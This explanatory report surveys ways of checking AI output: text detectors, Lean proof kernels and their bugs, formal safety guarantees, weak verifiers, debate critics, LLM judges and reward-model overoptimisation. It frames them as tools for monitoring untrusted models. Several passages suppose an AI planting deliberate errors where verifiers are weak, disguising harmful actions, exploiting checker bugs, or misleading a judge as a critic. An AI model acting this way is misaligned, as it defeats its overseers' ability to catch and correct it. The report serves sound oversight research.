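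RoBERTa would not have worked well at any threshold. It missed few machine-written passages only because it flagged nearly everything. On news, its AUROC was below 0.5 for all four models, meaning that it tended to rate real journalism as more machine-like than the imitations. Pangram separated the same passages almost without error, so they still contained detectable differences. RoBERTa had learned to detect features of a 2019 model's writing that were no longer present in the writing of current models.

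### A new version for each generation

Sadasivan and colleagues warned that detectors of this type need further training for each new language model, and Pangram's release notes support this. Pangram says version 3.1 improved detection of Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Users then reported that the detector was missing text by Claude Opus 4.6, so Pangram regenerated its training data with that model for version 3.2. By May 2026, the detector was classifying some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. Pangram (2026) responded with version 3.3, which it measured as three times better on GPT-5.5 Pro and more than four times better on Claude Opus 4.7. These ratios don't show how much detection had worsened before that release.

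Retraining did not have to make detectors flag more than a small share of human writing. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) reports false positive rates of 0.02% for English academic writing and 0.49% for poetry in the company's own tests. For the next major version, *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports a false positive rate of 0.0041%, or one human text in about 24,000, and a miss rate of 0.34%. It also reports an AUROC of 0.9916, which must come from a different and harder set of texts, because a detector with those two error rates would have an AUROC of at least 0.996.

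It is hard to predict how much worse a detector will do on text from a new model. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) tested two classifiers on models that were absent from their training data. One missed 23% of GPT-5.2's texts but only 1% of DeepSeek V3.2's. The other missed 3% and 4%, respectively.

Epoch AI independently tested commercial detectors in June 2026 on text written by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote passages of about 500 words, first in the style of a known author after seeing five samples of that author's work, and then on the same subjects from a short, plain request.

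| Detector | Human text flagged (of 495) | Plain machine text missed (of 297) | Imitations missed (of 297) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 | 0 | 30 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 | 2 (1%) | 32 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 (4%) | 1 (0.3%) | 53 (18%) |

Some of the misses were verdicts of "mixed" authorship, and counting those as catches would lower Pangram's miss rate from 10% to 6%. Scientific writing was the hardest to judge. Each detector missed at least about a quarter of the scientific imitations, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 that Gemini wrote.

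The two machine columns support both sides of the 2023 argument. Current models' ordinary prose is still easy to recognise, contrary to the assumption that it would blend in with human prose. But when a user asks for an imitation, the total variation distance between human and machine text seems to shrink, as Sadasivan and colleagues expected, and five sample passages are enough to make a difference.

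### General models reach the same level

General models were poor detectors until recently. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 of them by asking whether a person or a machine had written a document, without giving them examples or tools. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, judged the prose correctly 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest at 94%. These averages include human drafts that a model had rewritten, which are harder to classify. The table shows only documents written entirely by a person or entirely by a machine.

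| Detector | Kind | Human documents flagged | Machine documents caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | general | 0% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | general | 0.4% | 96.5% |
| Pangram 4.1 | narrow | 0% | 96.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | general | 1.3% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | general | 0.4% | 89.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | general | 14.4% | 89.5% |

In a larger test, Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 human-written English documents, Carbon wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works for Pangram Labs, which has little to gain from showing that general models match its product.

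Detection accuracy correlated strongly with general capability (0.94 across 61 models), so a weak general model would be a poor trusted monitor for this task. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would wrongly flag one human author in seven, while Pangram, which only classifies text, is about as accurate as the strongest models available. However, at list prices, checking 1,000 documents costs $376 with Pangram and $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol, which has similar accuracy.

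General models also need less preparation for each new generator. On 200 stories that appeared after the detectors' training data ended, accuracy was at most 3.4 points lower than on older fiction. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the company behind 99.8% of texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, so these companies' models still write in clearly different styles. It named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, so it could evidently recognise a model family's style without having learned the newest version's.

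General models can also be misled by clues that a narrower program might ignore. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must have been written by a human because it mentioned a date before the first chatbots. When it did this with human drafts that a model had rewritten, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80% to 35%.

Detectors sometimes disagree because they define machine-written text differently. Desai and colleagues counted even the lightest machine edits in one test collection as machine prose, though these changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing, so they left Pangram out of that part of the comparison. Better detection can't settle which definition a school or publisher should use.

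### Fresh examples on request

Whenever a new model comes out, the maker of a text detector can use it to generate thousands of correctly labelled examples. Developers who monitor AI agents cannot get genuine examples of hidden sabotage this way, because a model that commits sabotage on request is following instructions and may behave differently from one that does it secretly for its own reasons.

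Detectors of fake images and video have generally had more trouble with newer generators. The ceiling holds for any two distributions, so it applies to pictures too, but the usual problem resembles RoBERTa's. A classifier learns the traces that one method of making pictures leaves, and the next method leaves different ones. Fresh examples are also harder to collect, because fakes in circulation can come from unidentified tools and people often crop or compress them before posting.

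Retraining a detector works only while there is still a measurable difference to learn. Human and machine text have remained distinguishable through several generations of models, partly because most developers have little reason to remove the difference. If a developer rewarded a model for writing prose that detectors classify as human, TV could fall quickly, and each retrained detector would have less difference to learn. An untrusted model trying to make its harmful actions look ordinary would have its own reason to remove the differences between them.

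## Proof checkers and AI-written mathematics

Someone who factors 8051 by trying the prime numbers in order will go through 22 that don't divide it before finding that 8051 = 83 × 97. Checking that answer takes one multiplication, whether or not the source of the factors is trustworthy. The pair of factors is a certificate, a piece of information that makes a claim easy to check. For numbers with hundreds of digits, finding the factors can take thousands of years of processor time, but multiplying them still takes a fraction of a second.

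A formal proof is a certificate for a theorem. In 2026, AI models wrote formal proofs millions of lines long, and small programs checked them by fixed rules. Unlike spam filters and text detectors, these programs did not need new training examples each time the AI models improved.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program in which people or AI models write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. The major proofs of 2026 used one called Lean. Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that human experts have reviewed.

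An ordinary proof skips steps that a trained reader can fill in, but a Lean proof has to justify every step. A simplified proof that 2 + 2 = 4 shows what this involves. Lean builds the whole numbers from 0 and an operation S, which gives the next number, so 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(1). Two rules define addition: a + 0 = a, and a + S(b) = S(a + b). The proof is then

2 + 2 = 2 + S(1) = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4

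Each equals sign marks the use of a rule or a definition. A program can check the chain of equalities by comparing each step with the rules, which requires no understanding of what numbers are for.

Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes Lean's kernel as a small trusted component that has to check every proof. The kernel accepts or rejects proofs, but doesn't search for them or judge whether an argument sounds plausible. The rest of Lean, including the tools that help authors find proofs, can contain mistakes without letting in a false theorem, as long as the kernel is correct.

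This design meets the de Bruijn criterion, named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, a Dutch mathematician who began building an early proof-checking system in the 1960s. A proof assistant meets the criterion if it produces complete proofs that a small, separate program can check. Anyone who doubts the assistant then needs to trust only the small program, and can write their own checker if they doubt that too.

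A kernel also blocks everything that lacks a complete proof, whereas a spam filter delivers any message it finds no reason to block. An error therefore can't get past the kernel by looking ordinary. The kernel does reject true theorems whose proofs have gaps, but these false alarms take up the author's time rather than adding to a human reviewer's queue.

### What the kernels checked in 2026

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* recounts that Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, a reviewer exposed a serious gap two months into checking it, and Wiles needed about a year to repair it. In August 2026, dozens of agents running an Anthropic model wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. The final proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines.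 People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and no other mathematics, though they occasionally suggested priorities.

The agents reviewed each other's intermediate statements before trying to prove them, and these reviews were sometimes wrong. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that one agent approved a false lemma on the last day and discovered the error only after another agent objected. Without the objection, agents might have wasted time trying to prove the lemma. The reviews saved effort, but the correctness of the result did not depend on them, because the kernel would not have accepted a proof of a false lemma.

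The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries, was an even larger project. The original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. Checking the proof with a simple program exposed errors that had remained in the specialist literature. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were more noteworthy. The most substantial was in a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, takes a different route from the published argument.

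New results can go through the same check. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. An OpenAI model found the proof on 18 October 2026, and a Lean version was ready the next day.

Checking can be very fast. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line, AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Sutherland (2026) recorded the results from several checkers in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. One, con-leche, accepted all 1,468,418 definitions and theorems in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Another, nanoda, took about 28 minutes on 80 threads.

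None of this required a more sophisticated kernel. Longer proofs take more time and memory to check, and some steps involve heavy computation, but the kernel applies the same rules no matter how capable the author is. Wiles's reviewers, by contrast, had to understand some of the most difficult mathematics of their time.

### Does the statement mean what people intended?

A kernel confirms that a formal statement follows from the axioms, which is useful only if the statement means what its readers think. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it covers Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake, since nobody can prove a false statement, but a misstatement that is easier to prove than the real claim is more dangerous.

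Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture in Lean. The conjecture states that every even number n above 2 is the sum of two primes, p + q. Karazoupis replaced this equation with a condition that amounts to p + q − n = 0. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0, so 3 + 3 − 20 equals 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the condition for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, since the statement as written is true, but that statement isn't Goldbach's conjecture.

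People therefore still have to read the statement, and the difficulty varies greatly. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes two lines and uses definitions that experts had already examined. A 17-million-line proof could still have given one of the terms a different meaning somewhere. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that took the statement directly from Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result a day after its release.

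The classification is much harder to read. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and in mid-November Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. The same post argues that the best evidence for the definitions is that Axiom's agents proved the theorem. The proof is good evidence against a faulty definition that leaves a group off the list, because that would make the theorem false and impossible to prove. But a definition that lets too many groups onto the list would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove.

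The formal statement sometimes covers only part of what a paper claims. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Xena later counted 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. In December, OpenAI released six papers on four-dimensional spheres, which state that infinitely many "exotic" ones exist. The Lean proof covers a single example, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). One example is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, but the broader results depend on the written arguments.

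By mid-November OpenAI had withdrawn three of the October papers over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that formal proofs are more reliable, because about 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so three picked at random would all lack it about one time in six.

The written argument can also differ from the formal one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The paper also proves that no computer can faithfully translate mathematical prose into formal language in every case. A mismatch matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written proof or rely on its individual steps, but it doesn't undermine a formal theorem whose statement people have read and understood. Nor does the impossibility result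 stop an expert from checking one short statement.

### When the checker itself is wrong

Readers also have to look at the axioms, the statements that a proof takes for granted. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only the three standard ones that Mathlib relies on. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a way the company found to "prove" the same theorem in a few lines. In one extreme case, Lean's logical definition of an operation on text gave an empty result, while the compiled program returned the whole text. These results contradict each other, and any statement follows from a contradiction. Lean marked the proof as checked, but anyone who read its list of axioms would have noticed an extra one, which accepts the compiled program's answer on trust.

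A bug in the kernel is more serious, because the list of axioms may look normal. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel failed to check part of one kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part but had an unrelated bug, and the false proof exploited both bugs. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the report, and nanoda's bug had already been fixed.

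Multiplying the error rates of two checkers doesn't show how often an adaptive opponent will fool both, because the opponent can look for one proof that exploits a bug in each. The multiplication assumes that the checkers err independently and at random. Under that assumption, if each wrongly accepts one faulty proof in a million, both will accept only about one in a trillion.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, argues that kernels like Lean's do too much. Paulson also knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that the main kernel accepted. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI-assisted search had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. Because these bugs were found by a deliberate search, the result shows that a second checker can help,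 but not that one has ever stopped people from believing a false theorem.

More capable models have made this kind of attack easier. GPT-5.6 Sol helped find another kernel bug that July, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), from the same reference, reports fixes for three more found through AI testing. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. Still, rewarding an untrusted model for accepted proofs creates an incentive to look for one.

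Breitner responded by building con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a proof of a false statement, assuming ordinary set theory is consistent. A public test collection now has 36 Lean checkers, and several of them, written in different programming languages, accepted the Riemann proof. The volunteers also ran their checks on an exported copy that contained no executable code, in case the original files held something malicious.

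The kernel has therefore needed maintenance, like XCON and the spam filters. But XCON's maintainers had to add knowledge about new products, while Lean's developers were fixing the kernel so that it applied its existing rules correctly. Lean's developers could in principle finish that work, because the rules don't change when mathematicians or models improve.

### Verified software

Programmers can use the same method to prove that software meets a specification. This is harder than proving theorems in one respect, because the specification of a useful program is often much longer than the statement of a theorem, and people disagree more about what it should contain.

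Even a short specification can leave something out. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input fixes this, but the program might still send a copy of the list to a stranger unless another rule forbids it.

Checking narrow properties automatically works well in practice. Amazon lets customers write rules about who may open the files they store in its cloud. An SMT solver, a program that answers questions written in a simple logical language, can check whether any possible request from a stranger would satisfy those rules, whereas ordinary testing can try only some requests. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that such solvers run a billion times a day in these security controls. The solvers are predictable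 enough for this because their language is so limited.

Verified programs tend to fail in places that the proofs don't cover. A tester found two bugs in a program that its developers had proved correct in Lean. One would let an attacker stop the program from working, which the specification did not rule out. The other was in the C++ code that runs compiled Lean programs, and the proofs assumed that this code worked.

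For a developer who uses an untrusted model to write software, proof checking is still a large improvement on reading the code for signs of sabotage. The model can supply a proof with the program, and the kernel's result doesn't depend on the model's motives. Reviewers can concentrate on the specification and on the code that the proof assumes is correct.

### Proving that an AI system is safe

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending such guarantees to the behaviour of AI systems. In its framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate might show, for example, that the chance of an unacceptable effect is below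 a stated limit.

Capable models could help build the world model and search for the proof, and a small checker would confirm the result, as with Fermat's Last Theorem. A capability gap between the model and the checker would then be harmless, and possibly useful, because a more capable model would be better at finding proofs.

Unlike a proof in pure mathematics, a proof about the outside world is only as good as its model of that world. Suppose a warehouse robot must slow down whenever a person is within two metres. Someone could prove that it always will, assuming its sensors detect everyone nearby. The proof would be valid, but the robot could still hit a person standing behind a shelf. A more cautious model could allow for sensor failures, but the robot might then have to move too slowly to be of much use.

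The specification is an even harder problem, because there is no agreed definition of "harmless". An email that persuades a customer to change bank accounts could be good advice or fraud, depending on what is true, what the customer wants and what the sender knows. Specialists can disagree about a single prescription, as MYCIN's raters did. A formal definition would have to settle an enormous number of such cases in advance, and a model optimising against it could look for the ones it classifies wrongly, much as Karazoupis did with Goldbach's conjecture.

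A guarantee can be worth having even if it covers only some kinds of harm. A developer could require proof that an agent's program never changes files outside one folder, or never sends customer data to an unapproved address. Either proof would rule out some harmful actions, however capable the agent was. An agent with bad intentions could still write misleading advice in a file it was allowed to change, and a monitor would have to judge that advice by other means.

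Better models will probably make such proofs easier to produce, as they have in mathematics. They could also draft longer specifications that rule out more kinds of harm. But someone would have to read those specifications and judge whether they were right. So far nobody seems to have done that even for Axiom's 5,600 lines of definitions, whose intended meaning isn't in dispute.

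## Weaker models checking stronger models' answers

A proof checker needs a formal proof, and most AI output doesn't include one. Developers often have another model, the verifier, judge the answer instead. To measure how well this works, researchers use problems with known solutions and withhold the solutions from the verifier. They can vary the strength of the verifier separately from that of the generator, the model that wrote the answer.

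### Stronger generators make less obvious mistakes

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model served as both generator and verifier on 12 benchmarks, which included 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions. Each generator answered every problem 64 times, and the verifiers judged eight of those answers, half of them correct where possible. A verifier saw the problem and the answer, wrote out its reasoning and judged the answer correct or incorrect.

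Most verifiers accepted most correct answers, whichever model had written them, but the share of wrong answers they rejected depended heavily on the generator. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, which is smaller than Qwen2.5-72B but better at mathematics. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern in all three subjects. The comparison covers only problems that every generator got wrong at least once, so the difference doesn't arise simply because the stronger models' errors came from harder problems.

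The stronger models' errors were also less obvious. Zhou and colleagues had a separate model search about 99,000 wrong answers for contradictions, basic arithmetic mistakes and missing final answers, and these flaws became rarer as the generators improved. A weak model may contradict itself halfway through a solution, which a verifier can notice without solving the problem, while a strong model may overlook one case early on and reason consistently from there. Two verifiers that reasoned at length before giving a verdict also rejected fewer wrong answers from stronger generators.

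### When a better verifier helps

Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at judging answers, but how much this mattered depended on the problem's difficulty. Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty by how often the 15 models solved a problem on average. For problems solved 40% to 50% of the time, a verifier's solving ability correlated above 0.9 with its balanced accuracy. For problems solved 10% to 30% of the time, extra ability hardly helped. In mathematics, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. On easy problems, verifiers that could solve nearly everything still differed in how well they judged answers, probably because some were better at noticing subtle errors in other models' reasoning.

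Verifiers often work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are judging, so on hard problems they reject correct answers that differ from their own wrong ones. In 39% of the cases where GPT-4o rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, its reasoning contained a mistake in solving the problem. Comparing answers this way can make a verifier less accurate than random guessing. If a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one, it will reject every correct answer and, if the wrong answers are evenly spread, accept half of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 25%.

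The same experiments used verifiers to filter answers, discarding any that the verifier rejected. Filtering helped most when the generator was fairly weak. On one set of 181 mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than the larger Gemma2-27B, but only 2.5 points less accurate after GPT-4o had filtered both models' answers. With strong generators, or with very easy or very hard problems, GPT-4o was little better as a filter than Qwen2.5-7B, and neither improved accuracy by much more than 10 points. In those cases, a developer would gain little from buying a stronger verifier, at least within this range of models, which are all now well behind the frontier.

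### How many errors get through

A verifier can catch a smaller share of a stronger generator's errors without letting more errors through, because the stronger generator makes fewer. Suppose a weak generator gets 40% of its answers wrong and the verifier catches 80% of those errors, so undetected errors make up 8% of all answers. If a strong generator gets 10% wrong and the verifier catches only 40% of those errors, undetected errors make up 6% of all answers, and the user is still better off with the strong generator.

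Qwen2.5-72B let through 32% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers and 83% of Qwen3-32B's, or 2.6 times the share. If those rates held for all their errors, Qwen3-32B would have to make fewer than 39% as many errors as Llama-3.1-8B for fewer of its wrong answers to get through.

The invented example also assumes that the errors are honest, meaning that they come from a lack of ability and so become rarer as a model improves. Deliberate errors may not become rarer, because a model working against its operators can choose how many to make. If it plants 10 errors in 1,000 answers, a verifier that catches 80% of them misses two, and one that catches 40% misses six. The model can also plant errors where it expects the verifier to do badly, so a catch rate measured on honest errors would overstate how many deliberate ones the verifier catches.

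Frequent sabotage would still be risky for the model. If the verifier had an independent 40% chance of catching each of the ten errors, it would catch at least one more than 99% of the time. But a single planted error would get through 60% of the time, and even if the verifier caught it, a reviewer might think it was accidental.

### Marking olympiad proofs step by step

A more hopeful result comes from much harder mathematics. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), three of the leading models of the time (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) wrote solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems. Expert annotators, most with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. They counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier error, and judged 58% of the steps correct.

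Each of the three models then graded the steps in its own solutions. On all but a few problems, the share of steps where a model's grade matched the experts' was higher than the share of steps it had solved correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the models they check.

But that is a low bar, because a verifier that approved every step would agree with the experts on exactly the steps that were correct, and so would tie. A verifier can do better by catching a few errors, as long as it doesn't reject many correct steps. The table shows how seven of the 29 verifiers did on all the solutions.

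| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 93% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 90% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97% | 15% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% |

Llama-3.3-70B missed 90% of the wrong steps but agreed with the experts on about 61% of all steps, more than the 58% that the generators got right. The weaker verifiers mostly failed by approving nearly everything. Their ranking roughly matched their ability to solve hard problems, so this kind of checking may require some minimum solving ability.

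Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B is a narrow checker, built to score the steps of mathematical solutions. On an older test, it scored 78 out of 100 at finding the first wrong step. On Hard2Verify, it scored only 37, because the problems were harder and the models that answered them were stronger.

The results for gpt-oss-20B are more encouraging for trusted monitors. This small open model caught more wrong steps than Claude Sonnet 4. A longer chain of thought raised its combined score for accepting correct steps and rejecting wrong ones from 60 to 71, while a majority vote of up to 16 quick verdicts made hardly any difference.

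### Judges trained on older models' answers

Developers also train small models specifically as judges. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu et al., 2025) tested how well such judges evaluate answers from newer generators. Each judge was given a question and two answers from the same generator, one correct and one wrong, and had to pick the correct one. On a set of olympiad-style problems, the weak generators answered 17% to 26% correctly and the strong ones 42% to 50%.

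On those problems, every judge trained on the weak generators' answers did worse on the strong generators' answers. Stronger models' errors may be harder for any judge to spot, which could explain part of the drop. But retraining the judges on strong generators' answers consistently improved their verdicts on those answers, so outdated training must have caused some of it. The retrained judges did about as well on the weak generators' answers as the old judges had, and sometimes better. Text detectors need similar retraining, but their makers know which texts a machine wrote, whereas Singh and colleagues could label their examples only because the problems had known answers.

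### Adding a critic

Another approach is to help the judge through debate. In one form, a strong model proposes an answer and argues for it, a critic says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is correct. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its answer without a critic. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. The stronger model in each pair played both proposer and critic.

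The table shows the share of problems each model solved alone and how much debate improved the judge's verdicts, as measured by macro-F1. Macro-F1 averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones.

| Stronger model / judge | Task | Solved alone | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% / 29% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% / 13% | 14.0 |
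| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | 1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 (could be chance) |

Debate helped despite a large capability gap. Gemini 3 Flash solved very few of the puzzles itself but judged answers much better with a critic's help. In the three pairings with clear gains, judges endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

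Elasky and colleagues give two conditions for a gain. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. In the successful pairings, the judges did their own checking in at least 91% of the correct debate verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With gpt-oss-20B as the judge, that share fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, because it tended to summarise the critic's view instead of testing it. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either is enough by itself.

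Further rounds of argument did not measurably change the verdicts. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit from one independent critique, which uses less compute than a full debate.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and all the tasks had answers that a program could check. Elasky and colleagues did not train any model on the judges' verdicts. They cite earlier work in which debate and similar games succeeded less often as the capability gap between the overseer and the model it oversaw widened.

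For a trusted monitor, the critic's honesty matters more than any of these limits. In the successful pairings, the judges' verdicts were about as good as the critic's, with scores within three points of each other. Nobody had told the critics to mislead the judge, but a critic running on the same untrusted model as the proposer might. The judge can check only the objections that the critic raises.

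### A limit on saving human labels

Developers also use model judges to measure how often a new model is right or safe. Human labels are expensive, so they might have a judge score a large sample of answers and people score a small part of it. They then correct the judge's average by the average difference between the human and judge scores on that small part.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many human labels any unbiased method of this kind can save. For the same precision,

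human labels needed with the judge ≥ (1 − ρ²) × human labels needed without it

where ρ is the correlation between the true scores and the judge's scores. They then proved that ρ² is at most ½ if the judge's scores match the true ones at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. A judge that is no better than the model it grades can therefore save at most half of the human labels, however many answers it scores.

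For example, suppose a model and its judge are each right 90% of the time. The judge might approve every answer, in which case ρ is 0 and the judge saves no labels. The best possible judge with this accuracy would reject every wrong answer and a ninth of the correct ones. Then ρ² is 0.44, and 1,000 human labels could fall to about 560.

The saving can be far smaller when bad cases are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and 99.99% of the agent's actions are harmless. The monitor is right about 99.9% of actions, which is less than 99.99%, so the limit applies. If people label randomly chosen actions, the formula gives a saving of only about 7%. The monitor could still be very useful for stopping harmful actions, but it would save people little of the work of measuring how common they are.

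A weak judge can also rank stronger models in the wrong order. Suppose the judge's own answers to a set of yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key, and several better models correctly answer every question the judge does. Any other question a model answers correctly is one the judge got wrong, so the model loses a mark for it, and the best model ranks last.

In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot conversations, the saving in labels stayed below half except when leading models judged a much weaker one. But Dorner and colleagues say larger savings are possible where checking is much easier than answering, or where developers have plenty of data to train a specialised evaluator. If a judge made a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the minimum share of labels still needed would fall from half to an eighth. Narrow checkers with a good specification could therefore save more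 than half the labels.

Some human labels are also necessary to detect a judge's biases. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) considers judges that compare answers in pairs and may prefer elaborate ones. The judge's verdicts alone can't show whether the elaborate answers are better or the judge is biased toward them, but a few trusted labels can help test this.

### Training against a fixed checker

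In the experiments so far, nobody trained the generator to satisfy the verifier. Developers routinely train models this way, using a reward model, a checker trained to predict which answers people prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a developer optimises hard against such a checker. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller checkers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences.

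The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the generator writes n answers and the checker picks the one with the highest score. As n grew, the checker's score kept rising, but true quality rose and then fell. It followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd)

R is the gain in true quality over the generator's ordinary answers. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far selection has shifted the distribution of answers. For best-of-n, this divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α describes how quickly selection improves the answers at first, and β describes how quickly the checker's errors undo the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

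True quality peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or about 150 answers. More answers then make the result worse, and the whole gain is gone at d = 4, but that would take about 24 million answers. Lowering β to 0.2 raises the peak by 25% and moves it to about 1,400 answers.

β was lower for larger checkers, so true quality peaked higher and later. More training data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, checkers of every size were little better than chance. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the generator itself, followed a similar curve with ln d in place of the second d.

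Gao and colleagues found that a stronger generator did not exploit the checker more. When they replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter generator with a 6-billion-parameter one, true quality peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model, and the gap between the checker's score and true quality barely changed. This suggests that how hard a developer optimises matters more than the capability gap. But Gao and colleagues tested only two generator sizes, both from the GPT-3 generation, and warned that their formula might fail for models that can deliberately manipulate a checker.

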